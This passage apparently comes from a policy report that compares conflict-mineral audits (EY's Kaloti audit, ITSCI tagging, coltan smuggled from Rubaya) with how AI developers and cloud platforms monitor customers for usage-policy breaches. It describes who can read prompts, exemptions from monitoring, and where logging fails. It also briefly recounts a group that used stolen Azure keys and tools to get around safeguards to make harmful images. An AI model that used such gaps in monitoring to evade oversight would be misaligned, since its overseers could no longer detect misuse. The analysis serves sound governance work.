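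His successors then edited Kaloti's own report. They deleted the word "Morocco" and the mention of silver coating, and substituted "documentary irregularities". The reports they completed in September still contained an admission of a zero tolerance breach, so Kaloti and the DMCC blocked their publication. Kaloti also wrote to the DMCC, denying that its managers had known about the practice and blaming a language problem. Kerr found this account untruthful. At the DMCC's request, EY then reconsidered how serious the breach was. It interviewed the team member who had seen the scanner demonstration, and he was "100% sure" that Kaloti's managers knew about the false papers. EY nevertheless asked Kaloti to write to its supplier for the missing export documents, and Kaloti did so. A final set of reports followed in November.

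| | What the audit team recorded | Reports of September 2013, never published | Final reports of November 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver-coated gold | Four tonnes of bars from Morocco | "Documentary irregularities" in supply from "a North African country" | No mention |
| Cash dealing | About $5.2 billion in 2012 | Acknowledged, without the amount | A problem that Kaloti had since corrected |
| Seriousness | High risk, which Rihan raised to zero tolerance | One zero tolerance breach | "Fully compliant", in some areas after corrective action |
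| Period | All of 2012 | June to December 2012 | June to December 2012, plus later corrections |

Kaloti's false account to the DMCC helped reopen the finding, but much of the softening was less blatant. The parties shortened the period, redefined the ratings, moved unfavorable findings to a confidential document, and let later improvements replace the record of earlier failures. A buyer who read both published reports in full would not have learned about the silver from them.

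Kaloti, the DMCC and EY all had reasons to want a favourable audit. Kaloti was paying for it and wanted to keep its standing with the LBMA. The DMCC worried that a bad rating would hurt Dubai's gold trade. EY saw gold audits as a promising line of business, and some of its managers feared that it could lose its licence to operate in Dubai. Review by more senior colleagues, the usual remedy for a weak auditor, made things worse here because the reviewers were largely the ones who softened the reports. A gateway that hired a firm to certify its compliance with a developer's usage policy would have much the same influence over its auditor as Kaloti had over EY.

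Rihan resigned in January 2014 and went public the next month through the campaign group Global Witness and the BBC. In 2015 another accounting firm, Grant Thornton, audited Kaloti and found that it was still buying gold from Sudan, which EY's final reports had not revealed. Grant Thornton nevertheless gave a favourable overall opinion. The DMCC removed Kaloti from its list of approved refiners that April. By then the allegations had been public for more than a year, so it is hard to give the audit alone much credit for the removal.

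### What the court held

Rihan sued four of EY's British entities for his lost earnings. EY's lawyer told the court that the conduct of the audit was "none of his business". EY argued that its Dubai office had followed the local regulator's rules, that it owed Kaloti confidentiality, and that Rihan merely held a different professional opinion.

Kerr rejected these arguments. He held that the DMCC's approval didn't make the audit ethical, because the international code of ethics for accountants still required integrity and objectivity. He also held that confidentiality wasn't absolute, that EY was at least permitted to report the Moroccan gold to the LBMA, and that it should have ended the engagement by September 2013. He described EY's suggested changes to Kaloti's report as professional misconduct, and found that the British entities supervised and managed the Dubai office's work closely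 enough to be responsible for it.

The court awarded Rihan $10,843,941 and £117,950, according to *Ernst & Young*, an account by Leigh Day, the law firm that represented him. EY appealed but withdrew the appeal in December 2020 (Dowling 2021, *New Law Journal*).

The ruling is narrow despite the size of the award. Mayer Brown's *Lessons for employers and whistleblowing employees* (2020) points out that the court extended an employer's duty of care only in limited circumstances. EY owed that duty to Rihan, whose career it had damaged. Kerr did not decide whether a jeweller who had relied on the audit, or a villager near a mine in Sudan, could have sued. The case therefore gives auditors a reason to treat dissenting colleagues better, and perhaps to drop bad clients, but it doesn't make them generally liable to the people their audits are supposed to protect.

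### A conformant smelter on a forced-labour list

Buyers can also misread an honest audit by assuming that it covers more than it does. Taetle (2025), in *Conflict Minerals Compliance Basics*, describes a smelter that the US government had put on its Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act list even though the smelter met the requirements of the initiative's audit. The United States bars goods from companies on this list unless the importer can rebut a presumption that forced labour went into them. A brand that checked only the conformant list could therefore have had its products stopped at the border.

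Taetle works for Assent, which sells software for catching such problems, and he doesn't name the smelter. Part of his story can be confirmed. The Department of Homeland Security added 37 entities to the list, effective 15 January 2025, bringing the total to 144. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) quotes the department as saying they included companies that mine and process critical minerals from Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live.

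The most likely candidate for the company Taetle meant is probably Zijin Mining, a large Chinese mining company, but this is a guess. Mining Journal's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* page reported in January 2025 that the US had added Zijin to the list. In its response, Zijin Mining (2025) referred to the listing of a subsidiary and said that its companies in Xinjiang opposed all forms of forced labour. C4ADS's *Fractured Veins* (2023), an investigation by a Washington research group, had already found that major Chinese mining companies with operations in Xinjiang had obtained both LBMA accreditation and conformant status.

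The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *Further information about RMAP conformance* explains that a conformant facility's status doesn't extend to its parent company or subsidiaries. Both lists could therefore be accurate, because a refinery can pass the audit while a mine with the same owner is on the forced-labour list. Auditors also don't verify that a smelter obeys all applicable laws, and they don't fully screen for sanctions or trade restrictions. Risks at the smelter itself, such as the treatment of its workers, come under a separate standard.

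It is harder to explain why an audit would miss forced labour at a mine that supplies the smelter, because this is among the risks the audit is supposed to cover. But according to Gabos, the basic audit concentrates on these risks in conflict-affected and high-risk areas. Whether it detects the forced labour may therefore depend largely on whether the smelter and its auditor treat Xinjiang as such an area.

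### The case for the audits

The initiative doesn't claim that a conformant smelter is free of risk. It describes its public list as one resource for a company's wider due diligence, and each company remains responsible for its own compliance. For companies that want more, it has an additional module on environmental, labour and governance risks in the supply chain, which applies in all countries, and a standard for the smelter's own operations. The list has separate entries for these assessments, so buyers can see which ones a smelter has been through, though many may check only whether it is conformant.

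In 2025 the European Commission recognised the initiative's standards for the four metals, the first it had recognised under the EU's conflict minerals regulation. The London Metal Exchange accepts the initiative's general minerals standard under its own sourcing rules. Such recognition gives smelters a commercial reason to join the programme, though importers in Europe are still responsible for their own compliance.

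The strongest argument for the programme is that the alternative is often no inspection at all. Before auditors came to Dubai, hardly anyone outside the trade could have known that Kaloti, the city's largest refiner, was handling $5.2 billion in cash transactions in a year. EY had audited Kaloti's finances for the same year without raising any concern about the cash. The conflict minerals auditors uncovered it on their first visit, and Kaloti later began paying its customers by bank transfer. The failure came afterwards, in the reporting. The initiative's programme also has a safeguard that Dubai's lacked, because the body that reviews the reports belongs largely to companies that buy metal rather than to a government promoting its sale. Those companies also have a conflict of interest, since they need enough conformant smelters to buy from, but it is probably milder.

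Defenders also argue that smelters need time. An EY specialist who worked on the Dubai audits reported in March 2013 that none of EY's clients there could comply yet and that full compliance might take three years or more. Expelling them all would have ended whatever influence the auditors had. The LBMA's guidance gave refiners 90 days to deal with high-risk problems and a year for medium-risk ones. This seems reasonable for a refiner that is trying to improve, provided that its buyers can find out which problems it has been given time to fix, which Kaloti's buyers could not.

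## Tagging ore at the mine, and the coltan of Rubaya

An auditor at a smelter mostly checks documents that other people filled in thousands of kilometres away. For tin, tantalum and tungsten from central Africa, the record often starts with a numbered tag on a bag of ore. The International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI) has been the main supplier of these tags for most of the past fifteen years. By its own account, ITSCI monitors around 3,000 mines and supports exports of more than 23,000 tonnes a year, in partnership with the governments of Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda.

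### How a bag gets its tag

A mine needs approval before it can have tags. Under Congolese law, this approval comes from either a team from several organisations, an inspector or an independent auditor, according to Global Witness' *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022). Officials should check the mine again after a year but usually don't, so a mine that once got "green" status tends to keep it, whatever has happened there since. ITSCI also evaluated some mines itself, and Global Witness could see no legal basis for this.

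At the mine, a state official weighs each bag of ore, attaches a uniquely numbered tag, and records the number, weight and date in a logbook. The miners sell the bag to a trader, who may combine and repack ore from several bags. An official then tags the new bags and records which mine tags they replace. The exporter's papers list the tags behind each shipment, so a smelter abroad can in principle trace every bag back to a mine. ITSCI compares the entries, looks for anomalies such as a mine that seems to produce too much, and publishes its findings as incident reports. The most serious incidents, level 1, require immediate attention, and buyers may have to drop the supplier.

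The tin and tantalum industries created ITSCI, and their trade associations oversaw it until 1 May 2026, when an independent non-profit took over its administration, according to ITSCI (2026). Companies in the trade pay for it, largely through a levy on each tonne of ore. In Rwanda, the officials who are supposed to attach the tags work for the state agency that governs mining. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda’s smuggled coltan?* (2026) points out that Rwanda levies a 5% tax on exports of coltan, the ore that contains tantalum. Coltan has been the country's second largest export earner, after gold, since 2023. The government therefore earns money when smuggled ore is exported as Rwandan, even though its officials are supposed to keep that ore out.

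### Genuine tags on the wrong ore

A buyer can learn from a tag which mine it was meant for, but not whether the ore in the bag came from there. Smugglers therefore don't need to forge anything if they can get real tags that an approved mine hasn't used. A mine will have many unused tags if officials credit it with more ore than it digs.

In 2022 Global Witness reported that, in one mining area, up to 90% of the minerals that entered the scheme in early 2021 came from mines that had not passed validation. It linked a significant portion of them to conflict and human rights abuses, and documented similar problems at ten other locations, according to Mining Weekly's *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence*. Ore from an unvalidated mine isn't necessarily rebel ore, and many validations were out of date. But if up to 90% of tags give the wrong mine, they are little help in identifying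 rebel ore.

ITSCI denied tolerating deliberate misuse of its system and pointed out that it had recorded 1,300 incidents in 2021. Its staff therefore notice many problems, but the count doesn't measure how many they miss.

Much of the evidence of inflated production comes from ITSCI's own incident reports. One Rwandan mining company reported output that did not match the activity at four of its mines. A supplier to Kanzamin, one of Rwanda's largest coltan exporters, had implausible amounts of minerals in its depot. The national figures show the same pattern. Rwanda's development board has declared production of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year for the three ores together. Global Witness reports that the UN Group of Experts, which investigates the conflict for the Security Council, found that Rwanda's own statistics institute, independent geological studies and ITSCI's records all contradicted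 that figure.

For 2025, ITSCI counted 184 incidents involving implausible quantities or misuse of tags, 44 of them at level 1. Global Witness counted 70, perhaps because it used a narrower definition.

### The smelter audits stop relying on ITSCI

A smelter that bought tagged ore could once use ITSCI's work as part of its evidence in the Responsible Minerals Initiative's audits. The initiative had recognised ITSCI based on a 2018 assessment, which was valid for three years plus an extension, but took it off its list in October 2022. The initiative's *RMI Upstream Mechanism Recognition Update* (2022) explains that the period had run out and ITSCI had not accepted invitations to reapply. The notice came six months after the Global Witness investigation but doesn't mention fraud.

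Smelters could still use ITSCI, but from July 2023 auditors would fail any smelter that used it in high-risk areas without producing direct evidence of who its upstream suppliers were, how it had assessed and reduced the risks, what visitors had seen at the mines, and how the ore had travelled. This was a sensible change because it made smelters examine their supply chains instead of relying on the tag alone. How much it achieved depends on whether a smelter's evidence comes from its own visits or from the same exporters.

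The two organisations then spent more than a year negotiating. The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *Status of ITSCI application for upstream recognition* (2023) reports that in December 2023 the initiative was still waiting for an answer to terms it had sent in September. ITSCI put its application on hold that month. Metalnomist's *ITSCI calls on RMI to clarify* (2024) reports that the initiative paused the recognition process in July 2024 for at least a year. By June 2026, according to ITSCI, the initiative was closing the recognition scheme. ITSCI argues that outside recognition can weaken companies' sense of their own responsibility. It has an obvious interest in this argument, but buyers who look no further than a list of conformant smelters do let outside recognition replace their own checks.

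### Rubaya after M23 took the mines

The mines around Rubaya, a town in the Congolese province of North Kivu, supply around 15% of the world's tantalum. Armed groups made incursions there in 2023, and tagging stopped at the end of that year. By April 2024 the rebel group M23, which Rwanda's army supports, had captured the mines and monopolised their exports. ITSCI has suspended its work in all areas under M23 control, so no ore from Rubaya should now carry ITSCI tags.

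The ore kept moving, along a route described in allAfrica (2026), which carries Global Witness's summary of its investigation. Motorbikes and cars take the coltan towards the city of Goma, passing checkpoints where traders must prove to M23 fighters that they have paid the group's "taxes". Smugglers used to cross into Rwanda at night in remote places, but since M23 captured Goma in January 2025, they have often used the main crossing, in full view of Rwandan officials. In Rwanda, traders often mix the coltan with local ore and take it to exporters in the capital, Kigali. Trucks then carry it to ports in Tanzania and Kenya, and ships take most of it to smelters in China.

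M23 charges traders $4 a kilo, and the Rwandan government collects another $3. In autumn 2024 the United Nations put M23's income from the Rubaya area at about $300,000 a month, according to *Rebel group in Congo generates $300,000 monthly in seized mining area* (Banchereau, 2024). The Group of Experts later raised the estimate to at least $800,000, and estimated that more than 120 tonnes a month went to Rwanda between May and October 2024. At $4 a kilo, 120 tonnes would bring in only $480,000, so the rest must have come from other charges, such as those on production, or from larger volumes. *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (Mining Weekly) reports that the experts called this trade the worst contamination of the region's mineral supply chains in a decade.

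Four traders told Global Witness that they sold Rubaya coltan to exporters who belonged to ITSCI, and that the coltan then received ITSCI tags. In at least two cases the buyers attached the tags themselves, which only officials should do. One smuggler said he could telephone the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. Another trader received his tags in a town on the Congolese side of the border. Seven companies shipped almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025, and Global Witness found direct evidence that at least five of them had bought from Rubaya. According to an employee, Kanzamin had set up a small laboratory in Rubaya to test the ore. The company did not respond to the allegations.

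ITSCI replied that Rwandan officials don't have unlimited tags, because it hands them out every two weeks in quantities based on what each mine can plausibly produce. It also objected that Global Witness had not tied any specific shipment to the conflict. This is a fair description of the evidence, which consists largely of interviews with smugglers, undercover approaches to exporters and trade statistics. But outsiders would need records from individual mines to trace a shipment, and ITSCI refused to give these to Global Witness, citing commercial confidentiality.

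ITSCI also doubts the estimate of 120 tonnes a month. That rate would add up to 960 tonnes from May to December 2024, but exports of tagged tantalum ore rose by only about 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already high before M23 arrived, so the increase doesn't show how much was smuggled in total. Some of the ore also seems to have left Rwanda without ITSCI tags. Other countries recorded over 2,900 tonnes of coltan imports from Rwanda in 2024, and ITSCI had traced about 2,350. In 2025 they recorded 3,264 tonnes, of which ITSCI had traced 2,038. ITSCI cites the gap as evidence that it is no longer Rwanda's dominant scheme. The gap may also mean that some exporters have switched to schemes with less strict checks.

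ITSCI has suspended four of the exporters that Global Witness named. One, Philbert Trading Minerals, began working with a rival scheme, Better Mining, the month it was suspended. When ITSCI suspended another, Sunrise Metal Company, a new firm at the same address began exporting to three of Sunrise's former customers. Better Mining denies tagging conflict ore, and neither Sunrise nor the new firm responded to Global Witness. An AI developer that cuts off a reseller faces the same problem if the reseller can open an account under another name or buy from a less careful supplier.

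Sanctions do not seem to have stopped the trade either. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned James Kabarebe, a Rwandan minister, accusing him of coordinating exports from Congolese mines. That July, UN experts described smuggling at "unprecedented levels", according to the news article *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says*. Rwanda denies backing M23, and its spokesperson said the experts had misrepresented its security concerns.

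Global Witness reported that M23 still held the mines in September 2026 and warned that demand from AI data centres could make matters worse (press release, allAfrica, 2026). That month, Amnesty International accused M23 of summary executions, torture, forced labour and forced recruitment in mining areas (Radio Okapi, *Amnesty dénonce des exactions du M23 contre des mineurs dans l’Est*, 2026). Amnesty also said that the plunder of gold and coltan by M23 and Rwanda may amount to the war crime of pillage (allAfrica, *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026). *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes coltan as Rwanda's "de facto reward" in the conflict.

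Global Witness now advises companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they have directly checked the ore's origin and grade before export. ITSCI objects that Rwanda has real coltan mines, and that abandoning the whole country would hurt their workers, which the OECD's guidance was written to avoid. Mining jobs fell after the American conflict minerals law, which suggests the concern is serious. But a buyer who cannot tell Rwandan ore from Rubaya ore cannot support Rwandan miners without sometimes paying for ore from Rubaya.

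### One lot, from the mine to the phone

Suppose a Rwandan mine produces two tonnes of coltan a month, but officials record its output as five. With one tag per 50-kilo bag, the mine receives 100 tags and uses 40. An exporter puts the other 60 on three tonnes of coltan from Rubaya, for which M23 has already collected $12,000. The exporter ships this coltan with the mine's two tonnes and another 15 tonnes of correctly tagged ore. A smelter then processes the 20 tonnes with 80 tonnes from other countries. If all the ore is of the same grade, 3% of the resulting tantalum comes from Rubaya.

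| Record | What it states | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mine logbook | The mine filled 100 bags | It filled 40 |
| Exporter's papers | The five-tonne lot has 100 valid tags, all issued for this mine | Three of the five tonnes came from Rubaya |
| Smelter's audit | The smelter bought 20 tonnes of Rwandan ore with complete papers | Three of the 20 tonnes were smuggled |
| Component maker's questionnaire | The tantalum came from a conformant smelter | It did, and 3% of it came from Rubaya |
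| Brand's report | Every tantalum smelter in the supply chain passed an audit | Some of the brand's money may have reached M23 |

The logbook is false. The exporter's papers describe the tags accurately, but if the exporter attached those tags, it is lying about the ore. Everyone from the smelter onward may be acting in good faith and passing on exactly what they received, so better questionnaires, quicker replies or larger audit samples would not reveal the fraud. Someone who counted bags at the mine for a few days could discover it, and so could a laboratory that tested the lot before the smelter processed it.

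### Congo's complaints against Apple

The Congolese government has tried to hold Apple, the last company in the chain, responsible. In April 2024 its lawyers sent Apple a formal notice with questions about the company's suppliers. On 17 December 2024 it filed criminal complaints against Apple subsidiaries in France and Belgium. The alleged offences included covering up war crimes, laundering tainted minerals and handling stolen goods, according to Peters & Peters' *Democratic Republic of Congo pursues criminal complaints against European Apple subsidiaries* (2024). Congo also accused Apple of deceiving consumers by assuring them that its minerals were "conflict-free".

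Apple denied wrongdoing, saying that it did not buy the minerals itself and that it regularly audited its supply chain, according to Financial Afrik's *Ces trois T au centre du bras de fer judiciaire* (2024). For 2023, it had said that none of the smelters or refiners in its supply chain had financed or benefited armed groups in Congo or neighbouring countries. A company could sincerely believe this if its evidence looked like the table above.

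Apple also said it had told its suppliers to stop using the minerals from Congo and Rwanda. The German news site heise reported that Apple made this decision in early 2024 because it feared that worsening security might make it impossible to verify where the minerals came from. With that reasoning, Apple came close to conceding that tags and audits were no longer enough. Congo's lawyers welcomed the instruction but doubted that the suppliers would follow it.

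The Paris prosecutor closed the French case in February 2025, finding the allegations "not sufficiently well-founded", according to the news article *Paris prosecutor drops case against Apple over Congo minerals*. Congo's lawyers called this a "very partial dismissal" and planned to challenge it, Freight News reported. In Belgium, an investigating magistrate took up the complaint in January 2025. That investigation was still open in November, when Kitco published *US group sues Apple over Congo conflict minerals* (2025).

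Researchers at IPIS, the Belgian institute that surveyed Congolese mines, criticised the report on the trade by Congo's lawyers for concentrating on Rwanda and leaving out other neighbouring countries through which smugglers also move Congolese minerals. This criticism doesn't clear Apple or Rwanda, but it is a reminder that Congo, which brought the complaint, is also a party to the war.

Congolese former miners and their representatives had already sued Apple and four other technology companies in the American courts over child labour in cobalt mines, using a law against human trafficking. JURIST's *US appeals court dismisses DRC child labor case against Tesla* (2024) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2024 because the plaintiffs had to prove that the companies participated in the abuse, and buying cobalt through suppliers was not enough.

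On 25 November 2025 a campaign group, International Rights Advocates, sued Apple in Washington under the city's consumer protection law. It argues that Apple's claims of responsible sourcing are deceptive because its suppliers process coltan that probably comes from Rubaya. The group wants a court order against the marketing, not damages. Apple called the allegations "baseless", according to Infrastructure Brief. The group lists the case as pending.

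With this approach, the plaintiffs don't have to prove that Apple took part in anything at the mine, but they still have to connect its suppliers to Rubaya. In its 2026 investigation, Global Witness says only that conflict coltan "may have" reached Apple and other brands. Apple did not respond to Global Witness's allegations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Apple's non-response*.

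### What fingerprinting and digital ledgers can check

A laboratory can check where ore was mined from its chemical fingerprint, by comparing the composition of a sample with that of reference samples from known mines. In the example above, this could reveal that much of the five-tonne lot did not come from the mine on its tags. Germany spent millions of dollars developing such a test, called the analytical fingerprint, for the three ores. According to Global Witness, experts broadly accept the test, but Rwanda questions its reliability and has repeatedly refused to apply it. As a result, nobody has ever used it for its intended purpose.

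Some traders cite tests of their own. Halcyon, which buys coltan from the region, referred to fingerprinting when it denied having bought Rubaya ore in 2023. Traxys, a metals trader based in Luxembourg, said its Rwandan coltan had a different mineralogy from Congolese coltan. Such results are reliable only if the sample represents the shipment, and an exporter who chooses which bag goes to the laboratory can choose one with no smuggled ore in it. The test also needs a reference sample that came from the mine it is labelled with. If an official supplies Rubaya ore as the sample for a Rwandan mine, later shipments of ore smuggled from Rubaya will match it.

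Chemical fingerprinting also cannot show who controlled a mine, because coltan mined at Rubaya before M23 arrived is chemically the same as coltan mined afterwards. It can catch a false claim of Rwandan origin, which is the main fraud at present, but somebody still has to know what is happening at the mine.

Laboratories usually measure the grade of coltan before export, which already provides a cheaper warning sign. Global Witness saw one sample from Rwanda with a tantalum grade of over 41%, well above what is typical for Rwandan ore. The testing company said it could not comment. Exporters could get round a grade limit by blending rich ore with poor, but this would take some effort that they don't currently need to make.

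Regularly comparing each mine's tags with its real capacity would address the problem of spare tags more directly. ITSCI already does this, but Rwanda doesn't publish production figures for individual mines, so outsiders can't check the results. ITSCI argues that the OECD's guidance protects such data as commercially confidential. Publishing the figures would probably do more good than any new technology, though the check fails if the person who estimates a mine's capacity is involved in the fraud.

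Digital ledgers, including blockchains, would replace the paper logbooks with a shared record that nobody can later alter without detection. Each new entry contains a code computed from the one before, so an altered entry would no longer match the code in the next entry. A ledger can also reject a tag number that someone tries to use twice, or a lot that weighs more than the bags that went into it. But in the example, the exporter uses each of the 100 tags once and the weights add up, so the ledger would accept the false entry and preserve it permanently. Requiring a photograph and a satellite position with every entry would help, but an official could still scan all 100 tags at the mine and hand 60 of them to a smuggler afterwards.

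An AI developer's logs have a similar weakness when a request comes through a reseller, because any customer name in them is whatever the reseller entered.

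## Frontier models sold through cloud platforms

The large cloud platforms are the resellers that developers know best. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell other companies' models alongside their own, with the developers' permission. AWS does this through Bedrock, Microsoft through Foundry, and Google through a service long known as Vertex AI. These firms have lawyers, security staff and detailed contracts with the developers, so if they don't pass safety obligations on to customers, smaller resellers probably won't either.

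### Whose rules bind the customer

Whether a platform sells a model itself or lets the developer sell it there largely decides whose rules the customer accepts. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, while AWS sends the invoice. The customer accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. These give Anthropic much the same powers to question and suspend the customer as it has over its direct customers, and the same ban on unapproved resale applies. On paper, AWS therefore doesn't have to pass the policy on to the customer.

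AWS (2025) also applies its own responsible AI policy to its AI services, including other companies' models. The policy bans customers from using the models for purposes such as deliberate disinformation and unlawful tracking, or allowing others to do so. Customers that use a model for consequential decisions, including financial advice, must arrange appropriate human oversight. If the tax app from the earlier example ran Claude on Bedrock, both AWS and Anthropic would require human oversight of its advice, and both would rely on the app's owner to provide it.

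Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure and monitors customers for breaches of its own code of conduct and product terms, so OpenAI depends on Microsoft both to write suitable rules and to enforce them. Anthropic, however, remains the seller and operator of Claude on Azure, as Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports. An integrator that uses both there answers mainly to Microsoft for OpenAI's models and to Anthropic for Claude.

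Google develops its Gemini models and also runs the platform that offers them. For Claude, an archived version of Anthropic's service terms treats Google's Vertex AI much like Amazon's Bedrock, as an environment that another company hosts and manages.

Few of these contracts require customers to pass the whole policy on to their users. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock require customers to warn users that factual statements in the model's answers may be false, but not to copy the usage policy into their own terms. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has stricter terms, which treat a user's breach as the customer's own. The customer must report the breach immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include restricting that user's access.

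The clearest flow-down clause is in the terms Microsoft publishes on Azure for image models from Black Forest Labs. Anyone who builds an app on these models must bind their end users to an enforceable agreement that protects Black Forest Labs at least as well as the original terms and usage policy do. Black Forest Labs can enforce these terms itself as a third-party beneficiary, but it could have trouble finding out that an app had left the clause out.

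### Who can read the prompts

A developer can make little use of its right to suspend a customer if it can't see what the customer is doing. Under older Bedrock terms, AWS told Anthropic how much each customer used Claude and whether anyone had submitted harmful content, but didn't share the content. The August 2025 terms omit these notifications, though AWS's own terms still allow it to share information other than content. Mistral, a French developer, can also receive account and usage information from Bedrock, but the purpose listed in its terms is business analytics and support, not enforcement.

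Anthropic briefly obtained much more data from Bedrock customers in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the model on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep them for 30 days, and its staff could review them. Three days after the launch, AWS withdrew the model from all users at Anthropic's request, because of a US export control directive.

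By September AWS had changed the arrangement. *Change record* (2026), from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, shows that AWS deleted its sentence about transferring customers' content to Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a developer can now make human review a condition of access, but AWS does the reviewing. Bedrock blocks requests to the model from any account that hasn't agreed.

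As of early November 2026, the condition applied to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to these models for up to 30 days and searches it automatically. AWS staff may read flagged traffic, but Anthropic doesn't receive the content. For OpenAI's hosted models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic and checks it automatically, and for older Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no traffic.

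Azure also screens traffic to OpenAI's models automatically. When it detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review, usually by another AI model. Microsoft staff review the sample when the automated review is inconclusive or unavailable. OpenAI can't see any of this traffic.

Anthropic, the developer, can see more of how customers use Claude on Azure. Customers can choose whether the model runs on Azure's infrastructure or Anthropic's, but Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs in either case. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's trust and safety team even when the model runs on Azure.

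| | Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | OpenAI's models on Azure | Claude on Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requires human review, but receives no content | Receives no content | Operates the model and may review flagged content |
| Platform | Stores all traffic for up to 30 days; staff may read flagged content | Screens traffic; staff may read flagged content | Handles billing and, if the customer chooses, hosts the model |
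| Integrator | Sees its own app's traffic; must agree to review | Sees its own app's traffic; may apply to avoid human review | Sees its own app's traffic; may be able to avoid retention |
| User | Sees her question and the answer | Sees her question and the answer | Sees her question and the answer |

On Bedrock, Anthropic therefore has the contractual right to enforce Claude's usage policy, but AWS is the company that can see breaches of it. AWS can act on what it finds, because it may also suspend customers for breaking a developer's policy. Anthropic cannot check from the traffic whether AWS is doing this well.

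### Exemptions from monitoring

Some customers can avoid part of this monitoring. On Azure, customers that handle highly sensitive data can apply to have Microsoft stop storing their prompts and reviewing them by hand. Automated checks may continue, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. If the checks suggest severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on. For Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic decides which customers can have zero data retention, even though AWS holds the data.

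An exemption for a hospital's internal system affects mostly the hospital's own staff, but one for an integrator with millions of users removes the platform's stored record of all of them. The integrator may monitor its users itself, but the developer then depends on a company two steps away to notice misuse and admit to it.

Anthropic considers stored records necessary, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it can miss the pattern. Stolen credentials are also hard to detect without a record of a customer's normal behaviour. OpenAI introduced a similar data retention policy in August 2026, The Stack reports.

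Anthropic's compromise, developed with more than 100 customers, is to keep the logs in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's automated system searches them for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and warns the customer directly, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic plans to offer equivalent controls on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, which would remove some of the differences between the platforms.

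This should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials or one of the bank's employees is misusing the model, because the bank wants to know. It is a weaker check on a customer that profits from the misuse. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a warning, or how the system would connect misuse spread across several customers' separate logs. Until 31 December 2026, AWS gives eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, so for those customers it doesn't keep the kind of logs that Anthropic considers necessary.

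### How concentrated the market is

Checking platforms makes sense only if most model access passes through a few of them. The best public evidence is Cen and colleagues' map of relationships between organisations from November 2022 to October 2026. They ran monthly web searches for 36 model providers and used an AI model to extract the relationships from the documents they found. They then compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with the original documents. Forty-five were correct on all five details checked, one had the wrong status, and they couldn't check the other four.

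The AI model part of the map contains 1,204 companies, and the best-connected tenth account for about 85% of the recorded relationships. Cen and colleagues also calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, by squaring each company's share of the relationships and adding the results. The index is 0.036, about what it would be if 28 companies had equal shares and the rest had none.

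Google has the most supply relationships on the map, with 426. Microsoft is second with 331 and Amazon sixth with 198. These relationships cover chips, software and other services as well as models, so the counts don't measure how many customers buy models through each company's cloud platform.

The developers look more important than the platforms on a different measure. In the part of the map covering models, Cen and colleagues counted each organisation's contacts outside its own cluster. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the most. Microsoft came sixth, and Amazon wasn't in the top ten.

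The method probably exaggerates the position of the largest companies. The researchers searched by name for the 36 providers, which include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so these firms were likely to appear repeatedly. But the map does not weight deals by size, so a small pilot project can count as much as a contract worth billions of dollars. Cen and colleagues expect that concentration would be higher if they could weight companies by revenue.

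They also conclude that concentration is rising, but not all of their measures show this. The share held by the top tenth has trended upward since the end of 2023, but so has the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and a rise in that number means less concentration.

The map therefore supports the claim that a few firms dominate the industry's business relationships, but it doesn't show what share of model requests goes through the three cloud platforms. Customers who buy directly from a developer don't go through a platform's checks. Measuring the platforms' share would require traffic or revenue figures from the developers and platforms, broken down by sales channel.

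### What platforms do about abuse

If AWS finds a possible violation, it may email the customer to ask how it is using Bedrock. It can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't reply. If it detects apparent child sexual abuse material, it may block the request and report it to the US clearing house for such cases or another authority. Microsoft also emails customers once it has confirmed enough abuse. It usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases. If they don't, it may suspend or terminate their access. Neither company's documentation includes suspension figures, so it's hard to know how strictly they apply these procedures.

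In December 2024 Microsoft also sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over a scheme to resell access to its Azure OpenAI service. According to Microsoft's complaint, the group used keys stolen from paying customers and built tools to get around the service's safeguards. The group's customers used the service to make harmful images, including sexual images of real people without their consent. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

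The case shows that a platform can sue over misuse as well as close accounts. It also shows the limits of identity checks. The keys were stolen from genuine customers, so Microsoft's billing records identified those customers and not the people making the images. Microsoft said it had noticed the misuse in July 2024, about five months before it sued.

### Platforms as the checking point

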